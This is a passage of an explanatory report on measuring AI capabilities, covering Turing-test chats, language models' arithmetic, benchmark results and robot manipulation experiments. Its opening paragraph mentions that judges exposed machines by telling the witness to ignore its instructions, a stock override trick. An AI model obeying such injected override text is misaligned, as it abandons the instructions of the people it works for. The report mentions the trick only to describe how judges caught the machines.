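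Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions. The researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models. So the experiment shows that a suitably instructed model can pass for a stranger in a five-minute chat. Expert judges, or judges with money at stake or an hour to talk, might have done much better.

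The test also measures how human a program seems rather than how capable it is. The persona helped partly by hiding the program's ability, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. By 2025, interrogators were more likely to identify a machine because it knew too much than because it couldn't converse, as would have happened in Turing's day.

### A computer that could write but not add

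GPT-3 turned the savant profile upside down. It could write a news story that readers took for a journalist's, but it was bad at the arithmetic that ENIAC had done thousands of times a second. The table gives its accuracy when it had 50 solved examples in its input, using the figures in Muffo, Cocco and Bertino (2023), *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition*:

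| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 9.9% |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

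Accuracy on addition rose suddenly with model size. A version with 13 billion weights got about half of the two-digit additions right and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so if a model's success rate per digit rises from 45% to 93%, its success rate on three-digit answers rises from 9% to 80%.

Carrying is hard for a model that writes from left to right, because carries move from right to left. For example, 44,445 + 55,554 is 99,999, but adding 1 to the second number makes the answer 100,000 and changes every digit. The model must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit, and it has only a fixed number of layers to do this.

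The model also receives numbers as *tokens*, which are common fragments of text, rather than one digit at a time. A number such as 1234 may arrive as 12 and 34 or as 1 and 234. If the other number in the calculation is split differently, digits in the same column are in different places within their tokens. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy was higher for numbers that appear often in text, whereas a calculator's accuracy doesn't depend on how common a number is.

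Muffo and colleagues tested these explanations on the smallest GPT-2, with about 117 million weights. They trained copies of it on the same 12,000 additions or subtractions, written in different ways:

| How the training examples were written | Five-digit addition | Five-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0% | 0% |
| With a space between digits | 58.0% | 0.2% |
| As units, tens, hundreds and so on, units first | 72.9% | 75.7% |

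Spaces between digits make the model treat each digit as a separate token. This alone raised its accuracy on addition from zero to 58%, so splitting numbers into fragments had caused a large part of the problem. Subtraction hardly improved until the model also labelled each digit's column and started with the units. The tiny model then did far better than GPT-3, which had 1,500 times as many weights. But showing the steps was not always enough. GPT-3 got none of 100 five-digit additions right when given only four examples of this method.

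### Written steps, tools and reinforcement learning

Writing out steps helps a language model because everything it writes becomes part of its input. If it writes "5 + 5 = 10, write 0, carry 1", it can use that 1 in the next column instead of working out the whole chain at once. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022), models that learned from demonstrations of every step added numbers of up to 30 digits with 100% accuracy, although their examples had at most five digits.

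Later models also became much better at adding without written steps. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, far smaller than GPT-3, scored 100% on the simple additions in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). But in *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most had an appreciable error rate at 20 digits.

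Most mistakes were of two kinds. Sometimes a model lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one of them had an extra zero. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. At other times, a model carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. If a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it gets all 15 right 86% of the time. If it gets each one wrong 5% of the time, that falls to 46%. This simple calculation fitted several models' errors well.

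Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly all the sums right when it could write and run a short program. It made its few errors when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly. A language model that uses a calculator thus combines computers' old strength in arithmetic with their newer strength in language.

*Reinforcement learning* made models much better at choosing their own steps. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Because checking an answer takes little computation, the model can practise as much as its trainers' computing power allows, as Tesauro's backgammon network could.

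In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had given a language model mathematics and programming problems to practise on, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's design and size did not change, so the practice caused the improvement.

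### Mathematics and language in late 2026

According to the 2023 survey, language models of this kind solved fewer than 10% of competition problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

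The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and that separate programs then checked the proof, which took a day. Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond what he knew well in some of the mathematics. The mathematician James Maynard said that no person yet fully understood the proof.

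People have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. EQP had also proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, after mathematicians had failed to do so. But EQP could only manipulate equations, whereas Claude is a general language model that can also draft a letter.

People disagree about what this means for other work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, arguing that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the skill may not reach far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model might prove such theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.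 These views are compatible because a program can check a proof, but nobody can write a quick, reliable test of whether a wedding was well planned, so reinforcement learning has less feedback to train on.

Exam questions lie between these cases, since they have definite answers but cover many subjects. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level, from mathematics to the humanities. In early 2025 GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). Those scores were low partly because the creators had rejected every question that leading models could answer, and later models scored much higher.

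The remaining weakness is unreliability on easy questions. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues collected model failures shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Besides questions about pictures, they tested basic arithmetic, applying a rule for rearranging symbols, and following an instruction that goes against how a model would normally write. Models often got a question right once but not every time, so they evidently had the abilities but did not always use them.

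Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on these questions over the previous six months. Even so, the best language models can attempt almost any question a person can type but may get an easy one wrong on the second try. Early computers were uneven in a different way. ENIAC could do very little, but it gave the same right answer every time when its tubes were working.

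## Controlled experiments on robotic manipulation

Testing a robot takes much longer than testing a language model. A computer can mark thousands of a language model's answers in minutes, but someone has to reset the objects after each of a robot's attempts, for example by putting a mug back on the table. Experiments on manipulation are therefore small, and most laboratories use their own robots and objects. No benchmark has tracked manipulation from year to year as ImageNet tracked vision, so the evidence comes from separate experiments that are hard to compare.

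### Towels, bins and a Rubik's cube

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot, the PR2, to fold towels it had not seen before. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras and searched for corners, which the program identified by the towel's shape rather than its colour or pattern. Once the robot held two neighbouring corners, it could stretch the towel out and follow a folding routine.

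The PR2 folded the towel in all 50 trials, so its true success rate was probably at least 93%. But the robot took almost 25 minutes per towel on average. The program also relied on every towel being a rectangle, so a shirt would have needed different rules.

In 2016 Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google taught robot arms to grasp through practice instead of rules. Up to 14 arms made 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. These attempts trained a convolutional network to predict from a camera picture whether a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp. The arm then followed the movement rated most likely to succeed and kept revising it as the gripper approached. The robots could check automatically whether they were holding something, so nobody had to label the pictures.

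In a test of 100 grasps on new objects, the network failed 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a hand-designed method. In 2018 another Google team used reinforcement learning to train a system that succeeded in 96% of about 700 grasps, compared with 78% for the 2016 method on the same test. The newer system had also learned to push crowded objects apart before gripping one. But a grasp counted as a success if the arm lifted any object, so the robot did not have to choose a particular one or hold it in a way that made it usable.

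In 2019, OpenAI trained a network for a more delicate task, turning the faces of a Rubik's cube with a single robot hand. The network practiced entirely in simulation, where it could get the equivalent of thousands of years of experience. Skills learned in simulation often fail on a real robot because no simulator gets friction, weight and timing exactly right. OpenAI reduced this sim-to-real gap by constantly varying such properties in the simulation, so that the real hand would be one more variation for the network to handle.

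The hand solved the cube in six of ten attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in two of ten when it took 26. If each turn was equally likely to succeed, these rates imply that the hand completed 94% to 97% of turns. These estimates are rough, because two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The network also received data from sensors inside the cube on how far each face had turned.

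An ordinary search program worked out which faces to turn. This reasoning, which most people find difficult, was easy for the computer, and the only hard part was carrying out the moves.

### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

None of these systems could follow a new instruction in ordinary language. In 2023 Google DeepMind addressed this with RT-2. Its researchers took a model that had learned from pictures and text on the web and trained it further on about 130,000 recorded examples of robots working under a person's remote control (teleoperation).

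RT-2 output each movement as text, in the form of eight whole numbers. These specified whether to stop, how far to move and rotate the hand in three directions, and how far to open the gripper. Most of the numbers had 256 possible values. If the hand could move up to 10 cm either way in one step, neighbouring values would differ by less than a millimetre.

DeepMind tested RT-2 in more than 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as its predecessor, RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. When told to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur.

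RT-2 learned facts from web data, such as that dinosaurs are extinct, but it did not learn any new movements from it. It could apply a familiar grasp to a new object, but it could not learn to fold a shirt from text about folding shirts. The largest version was also slow, issuing only one to three commands a second.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Google called RT-2 a *vision-language-action model*, because it takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a more recent one from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model, π0.7, has about 5 billion weights and works in a loop:

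1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene. One faces forward, one sits on each wrist, and some robots have another at the back. The model also receives up to six earlier pictures from each camera, taken a second apart.
2. A vision network turns the pictures into lists of numbers, as in chat models that accept pictures. The positions of the robot's joints and the written instruction join these lists.
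3. A network with 4 billion weights, which began as Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, processes all of this together.
4. A smaller transformer, the *action expert*, uses the results to produce the next 50 commands for the joints and grippers.
5. A simple controller drives the motors towards the commanded positions. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new set based on more recent pictures.

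Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so each set of 50 covers one second of movement. The robot follows a set for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before replacing it. Short sets let the robot respond when something slips, and producing several commands at once keeps the movement smooth while the model calculates the next set.

The action expert starts with random numbers and improves them in five steps, a method called *flow matching*. Suppose a robot has to reach past a cup. In half of the training examples the hand passes 20 cm to the left of the cup (−20), and in the other half 20 cm to the right (+20). A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average, 0, and the hand would knock the cup over.

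In flow matching, training mixes each example with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the mixture towards the example. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the starting value is −5, a perfectly trained network would move the value in five steps to −4.0, −4.2, −7.7, −13.9 and finally −20. From a start of +5, it would end at +20, and in both cases the hand misses the cup.

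Training examples come mainly from teleoperation. Often the operator moves a copy of the robot's arms, and the real arms follow. The computer records the pictures, joint positions and commands, so every moment of a recording pairs a situation with the movements the operator chose. The network learns to predict those movements, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

If a robot that copies people in this way makes a small mistake, it may end up in a position that no operator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Examples of people recovering from mistakes help. π0.7 also learned from failed attempts and poor performances. To stop it from imitating these, the company labelled its recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. When the robot works, its instructions specify a fast performance of quality 5 with no mistakes.

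Ai and colleagues tested these labels by training eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They trained on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of their recordings, or on all of them, with and without the labels. Models with labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, which could make a model worse if it had no labels. Being able to use worse recordings helps because good teleoperation is expensive, while every robot produces plenty of mediocre attempts.

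### Does training on many tasks help?

Developers of robot foundation models hope that training on many tasks will make new tasks easier to learn, as it did for language models. Physical Intelligence's videos can't show whether it does, because a robot's success might come entirely from its training examples of the task shown. The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) tested this with a careful comparison, which its LBM Team describes in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025).

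The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which covered more than 500 of its own tasks and included public data from other robots. It then tuned copies of this model for individual tasks and compared each copy with a model of the same design trained only on that task. Any consistent difference should come from the earlier, broader training.

TRI ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real trials included 50 for each combination of task, model and condition. The people running them did not know which model was controlling the robot. They tested the models in random order, and a picture laid over the live camera view helped them return every object to the same place. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed about success in only 2.3% of them.

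Broad training helped. On three real tasks from that training, the tuned model clearly beat the single-task model on two, and the results on the third were too close to show which was better. The team also invented five longer tasks, including coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The tuned model had a clearly higher success rate on two of these and completed clearly more of the steps on four.

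The largest real-world difference was in setting a breakfast table, which the tuned model sometimes finished and the single-task model never did. When trained on only 15% of the examples for that task, the tuned model still got further than a single-task model trained on all of them. In simulation, broad training cut the number of examples needed for a given level of performance by more than 70%.

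It also made the robots less sensitive to changes in their surroundings. In simulation, the tuned model was clearly better than the single-task models on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of the 16 when the team changed the conditions. The single-task models had evidently relied more on details of the original setting, as ImageNet classifiers did with backgrounds.

But without tuning, the broad model never clearly beat the single-task model in eight comparisons on real robots, and it was clearly worse in three. TRI later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have contributed to these results. Tuning could also go wrong. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of its 200 attempts, and in 89 attempts the robot never left its starting position.

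Even 50 trials can be too few to detect a real difference between two models. If a robot succeeds in 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 36% to 64%, so two models usually have to differ by around 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. TRI also tested only one trained copy of each model, and more trials on that copy would not measure how much the results might change if the same model were trained again.

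The study provides little evidence about how capable robots are in general, because the team chose tasks at which it expected the models to succeed about half the time. It provides much better evidence about which kind of training works.

### Holson's household challenges

A laboratory that chooses its own tasks can choose ones that suit its robot. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson (2025) avoided this by publishing 15 household tasks for anyone to attempt. He meant them to be too hard for the robots of the time, which typically learned jobs of 10 to 30 seconds from hundreds of demonstrations. Most had no sense of touch and could do little with their fingers except open and close them. He estimated that they were accurate to about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough to fold a towel but, he thought, not enough to use a key.

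A team could win by submitting an uncut video of a general-purpose robot doing the task without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. A few months later, Physical Intelligence attempted most of the list with an earlier model, π0.6. The ticks in this table mark the tasks that it counted as successes:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door ✓ |
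| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt ✓ | Turn a sock inside out ✓ | Hang a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window ✓ | Make a peanut butter sandwich ✓ | Use a key ✓ |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | Use a dog-waste bag ✓ | Peel an orange |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter ✓ | Clean peanut butter off the gripper ✓ | Wash a greasy pan ✓ |

Other teams won the bronze medals for the door and the socks. Physical Intelligence's robot also peeled an orange, but it needed a tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* gives the company's total as 11, apparently including the orange. The robot could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

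Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. Counting partial successes, the robots completed an average of 72% of a task. According to Understanding AI (2026), they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. For the sock task, operators recorded 176 successful examples in about eight hours.

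Physical Intelligence does not say how many attempts it made, so nobody can work out how precise the 52% is. It also tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had no earlier robot training, on the same examples. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with TRI's finding that training on other tasks helps.

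A contest that requires a single video cannot measure reliability. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one good video in 22 attempts. The videos do show that a task is possible with existing hardware, which surprised Holson. He had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He had also thought that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but the company's robots did both using only cameras.

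Small departures from the rules also matter. Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, so that it would have to shift the right key into position with its fingers, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table. Holson told Scientific American that the robot's skills might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The reported success rates don't measure this, because the company tuned the model for each task and then tested it on that same task.

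### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* because robots had completed the first list so quickly. Several require fast movement, which the first list did not. They include catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, hammering a nail flush with the wood and throwing a yo-yo. Others call for finer control of the fingers. In one, a robot has to sort five playing cards while holding them so that an opponent can't see them.

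Some of the tasks are hard for people too. Holson can slide a fried egg onto a plate without breaking the yolk only about two times in three. Putting on a duvet cover took him about four and a half minutes, and he allows a robot ten times as long as a human, or 46 minutes.

Around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the 15 tasks. This does not prove that robots can't do them, since companies may have had little reason to demonstrate tasks such as using a yo-yo. But other evidence suggests that at least some of the tasks were still hard. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoid robots at an August competition broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails.

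Robots continued to improve at the original tasks. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company RobotEra peeled an orange without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It was 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had been with a tool. RobotEra's robot also turned a sock inside out 30% faster, after training on 32% fewer examples. These are large improvements for four months, but they are in speed and the amount of data needed, and GMT8 Press gives no success rates.

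### New tasks and unfamiliar robots

Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 in April 2026. Unlike the model that attempted Holson's list, it could make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without separate tuning for each job. It performed about as well as the company's earlier specialist models on their own tasks, and was faster than them at folding laundry and assembling boxes.

The transfer tests are more informative because they show whether the model can do more than repeat its training. Ai and colleagues tested robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, giving them series of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed clearly more of these instructions than the company's earlier models.

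The researchers also gave instructions that contradicted the training examples. In training, robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, they were told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models tended to ignore the instruction and sort the items as in training, while π0.7 could usually follow it. π0.7 was therefore not merely recognising the scene and replaying the movements that went with it.

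In another experiment, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The company had recorded folding only on smaller, lighter robots. Operators of those robots usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better.

Ai and colleagues compared this with ten expert teleoperators, who had an average of 375 hours' experience but had never folded a shirt with the heavy arms:

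| | Successful folds | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Expert teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The comparison is a good test of transfer because the model and the human operators both had to use a robot that was new to them. It also suggests that the robot itself caused many of the failures. It does not show human-level folding, since the operators were controlling the robot from a distance and would have folded the shirts much better with their own hands.

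π0.7 had more trouble with new tasks than with new robots when the tasks had many steps. It could wipe a pair of headphones or scoop rice into a cooker, although the company had recorded no examples of either. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions such as "open the air fryer".

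The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train a second model to give the next instruction based on the scene. With this model, the robot could do the job about as well as it had with a human coach. Nobody had to record new movements, because π0.7 could already perform the individual steps and had needed help mainly with choosing and ordering them.

The air fryer task may not have been entirely "unseen". The company searched its training data and found two recordings from a home in which a robot handled an air fryer, plus related examples in a public collection. None looked much like the test, but with a training set this large, even the company can't be sure that a task is completely new. Vision researchers had the same difficulty in telling recognition from memory, and some avoided it by taking new photographs.

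The company also retrained the model without the fifth of its robot data that had the most varied tasks. This model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks than one trained without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, so the variety of tasks made the difference. Recording the same job thousands more times would therefore be a poor way to teach a robot new ones.

According to Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. For new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, its success rate was between 60% and 80%. These rates are impressive for a robot that has never done the job, but they would make it a frustrating assistant. With an 80% chance of succeeding at each job, it would get ten out of ten right only about 11% of the time.

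### Chat models at the controls

π0.7 began as a vision-language model and then learned from many robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested what such models could do without the robot training. In July 2026 they published results for twelve chat models, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude.

The main manipulation test used LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received a picture of the scene and readings from sensors in the gripper. It replied with seven numbers that controlled how the gripper moved, turned and opened or closed. Each model made 200 attempts, five for each task.

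The chat models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of about 3% to 10%. Newer models reached and touched the right object more often than older ones, so they were improving even where their success rates stayed close to zero. More reasoning time made little difference for most models.

Adding a small red cross to the picture from the gripper's camera helped much more. The model could move the cross and look up which object was under it and how far away that object was. On a smaller set of ten tasks, this raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. With 50 attempts for each condition, a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. Much of the difficulty was therefore in judging where things were, a skill that object-naming benchmarks barely test.

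The chat models also did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the chat model could accept, change or replace it. On the standard tasks, however, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the chat models supervising it. Claude Mythos Preview was a worse supervisor than two older versions of Claude because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

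Berman and colleagues then designed three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all on its own. Several chat models now helped, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. Each model made only 36 attempts, but the results are consistent with the air fryer experiment. A general model can contribute knowledge of what to do next if another model can already control the arm.

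All of these manipulation results come from simulation, and a real arm would probably have been harder to control. The only physical robot in the study was a four-legged one that walked but had nothing to grasp with. One Claude model judged a small bin to be safely to the left of the robot's path, then walked the robot into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Models released since July may do better, and the researchers expected them to.

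### Shared tests

Apart from the medals that Holson awarded, almost every result so far comes from the organisation that built the system. Even an honest developer can make its system look more capable than it is, because it knows which lighting suits its cameras and which mug its gripper can hold, and can adjust both until a demonstration works. TRI ran blind trials so that its staff couldn't favour a model, but it still chose the tasks.

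RoboArena, which Pranav Atreya and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes more of these choices away from developers. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot arm, invented their own tasks. They ran two models on each task without knowing which was which and recorded which did better. They made more than 600 comparisons among seven models. With so many evaluators, a developer can't easily prepare for a particular table or mug. But comparing models in pairs only ranks them, so even the top-ranked model could be poor at most of the tasks.

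Competitions give every team the same tasks. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026) reports that 526 teams from 27 countries entered a contest that extended testing from simulation to real robots. The organiser, AGIBOT, makes robots, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the tasks were representative. Even so, teams that have to perform on a set day can't film many attempts and publish only the best one.

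Public events also expose failures that a company might leave out of its videos. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor in Australia, writes that robots in the practical contests at the August 2026 games struggled with small imperfections, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts. In his view, the hardest part is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do. A test that resets the table after every failure doesn't measure that ability.

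Companies have rapidly reduced the training a new task requires. In August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could do a new task after a single human demonstration, Understanding AI reports. Another start-up, Skild AI, soon announced that its model could learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from one video. Less than a year earlier, Physical Intelligence had needed 176 examples for the sock task. The comparison is rough, because the difficulty of a new task depends on how closely it resembles the tasks the model was trained on.

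Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that changes in the background were no longer much of a problem, at least for his company. He was less confident about changes to the object itself. For example, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip might not cope with a backpack that has buckles.

Long jobs are also largely untested. The most impressive demonstrations involve work that a person could finish in a few minutes, whereas assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep track of up to 15 minutes of past events by summarising them as text. Memory is only part of the problem, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, such as dropping a screw.

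## Observation of robots at work

A robot at work, unlike one in a laboratory trial, has to operate for months with whatever arrives, and its owner has to find it worth the money. Most robots that meet these demands never have to handle varied objects.

### Scripted arms and robots that choose their movements

Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement, whether or not it has a camera. A typical arm welds the same joint on thousands of car frames. The total is therefore evidence of how useful scripted motion is, but provides little evidence of how well robots manipulate varied objects.

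The more flexible arms are rare. Amazon, for example, had more than a million robots by October 2026, but only several thousand were arms that pick up goods or parcels, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). If that means fewer than 10,000, such arms make up less than 1% of the total. Most of the other robots carry shelves or carts.

### Epoch AI's grades

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a survey of robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded the best robot they could find for each of 14 tasks, whether it was a humanoid, an arm or a drone. They used five grades:

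- *Early research*: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- *Significant limits in lab*: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- *Validated in lab*: robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled places.
- *Pilot*: robots do the real job, but in few places or within narrow limits.
- *Production*: robots do the job commercially and have proved their economic value.

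| Grade | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility | | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot | | | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
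| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |

All three navigation tasks had left the laboratory, but only one of the eleven handling tasks had. Rivière and Denain chose tasks that matter economically, use skills with other applications, and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge how well robots do them. The last condition excludes jobs that no robot company has tried, so the list probably makes robots look more capable than they are.

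The grades also depend on how broadly a task is defined. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The cable task still got a low grade because it required working inside a cramped computer case.

At least one grade is probably out of date. In February, Rivière and Denain knew of no real-world use of robots for sorting packages on a conveyor. Understanding AI reports that by September, turning packages to face the right way was one of four jobs that made up a substantial share of humanoid deployments. The others were moving fairly rigid objects, packing boxes and folding clothes.

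### Amazon's Vulcan

The production grade for picking is based partly on Vulcan, a pair of Amazon robots that put goods into fabric shelves and take them out. The compartments are crowded, and elastic bands across the front keep things from falling out. People put items into these shelves by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, explain how the storing robot works:

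1. A person checks each item, rejects unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person can feed three robots.
2. Up to 32 items wait in a rack beside each robot.
3. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each compartment.
4. The software picks an item, a compartment and a movement that are likely to work together.
5. A second machine pulls the elastic bands aside.
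6. The robot pushes the contents over with a thin metal plank if necessary, and small conveyor belts in its gripper feed the new item in.

Amazon's staff checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item stayed in the gripper, so the robot could try again | 9.3% |
| Something fell on the floor | 3.8% |
| Other defects, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |
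| Something was damaged | 0.2% |

The success rate was 90.7% when the item could go straight into free space or on top of another item, and 66.7% when the robot first had to push other things aside.

In March 2025 the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stored 243. Three robots fed by one person could therefore store about 670 items an hour, almost three times as many as a person working alone. But at these rates each robot would drop an item about every six minutes, and someone would have to pick it up.

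Taking things out is harder in one respect, because the customer has already chosen the item. *Vulcan Pick* reports a success rate of over 90% in a six-month trial with more than 12,000 customer orders. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* reports that this rate excludes requests the robots didn't attempt. From January to March 2025, the warehouse's software assigned 6,561 requests to the robots. They attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of the attempts but 71.5% of the requests. In most of the other cases, the robot's software couldn't find a safe way to get the item out. Another robot then had to carry the whole shelf to a human worker, which can add to congestion.

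These counts are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's report. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouses at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. The robots may have improved after March 2025, or the roboticists may have been describing other machines. The roboticists may also have counted only serious failures, since the storing robot damaged something in just 0.24% of attempts. But Epoch AI defined the task as requiring more than 99% reliability, and Vulcan's published results fall well short of that, so "pilot" would have been a better grade for Vulcan.

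Vulcan has also spread slowly. Leonida (2025) reported in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that a trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30. Fortune (2025) reported that more sites in the United States and Germany would follow in 2026. By October 2026 Amazon was planning to expand Vulcan's use in 2027, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still listed Vulcan only in Spokane and Hamburg. Proteus, an Amazon robot that moves carts, was already working in 25 American warehouses, according to FashionUnited's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robots*.

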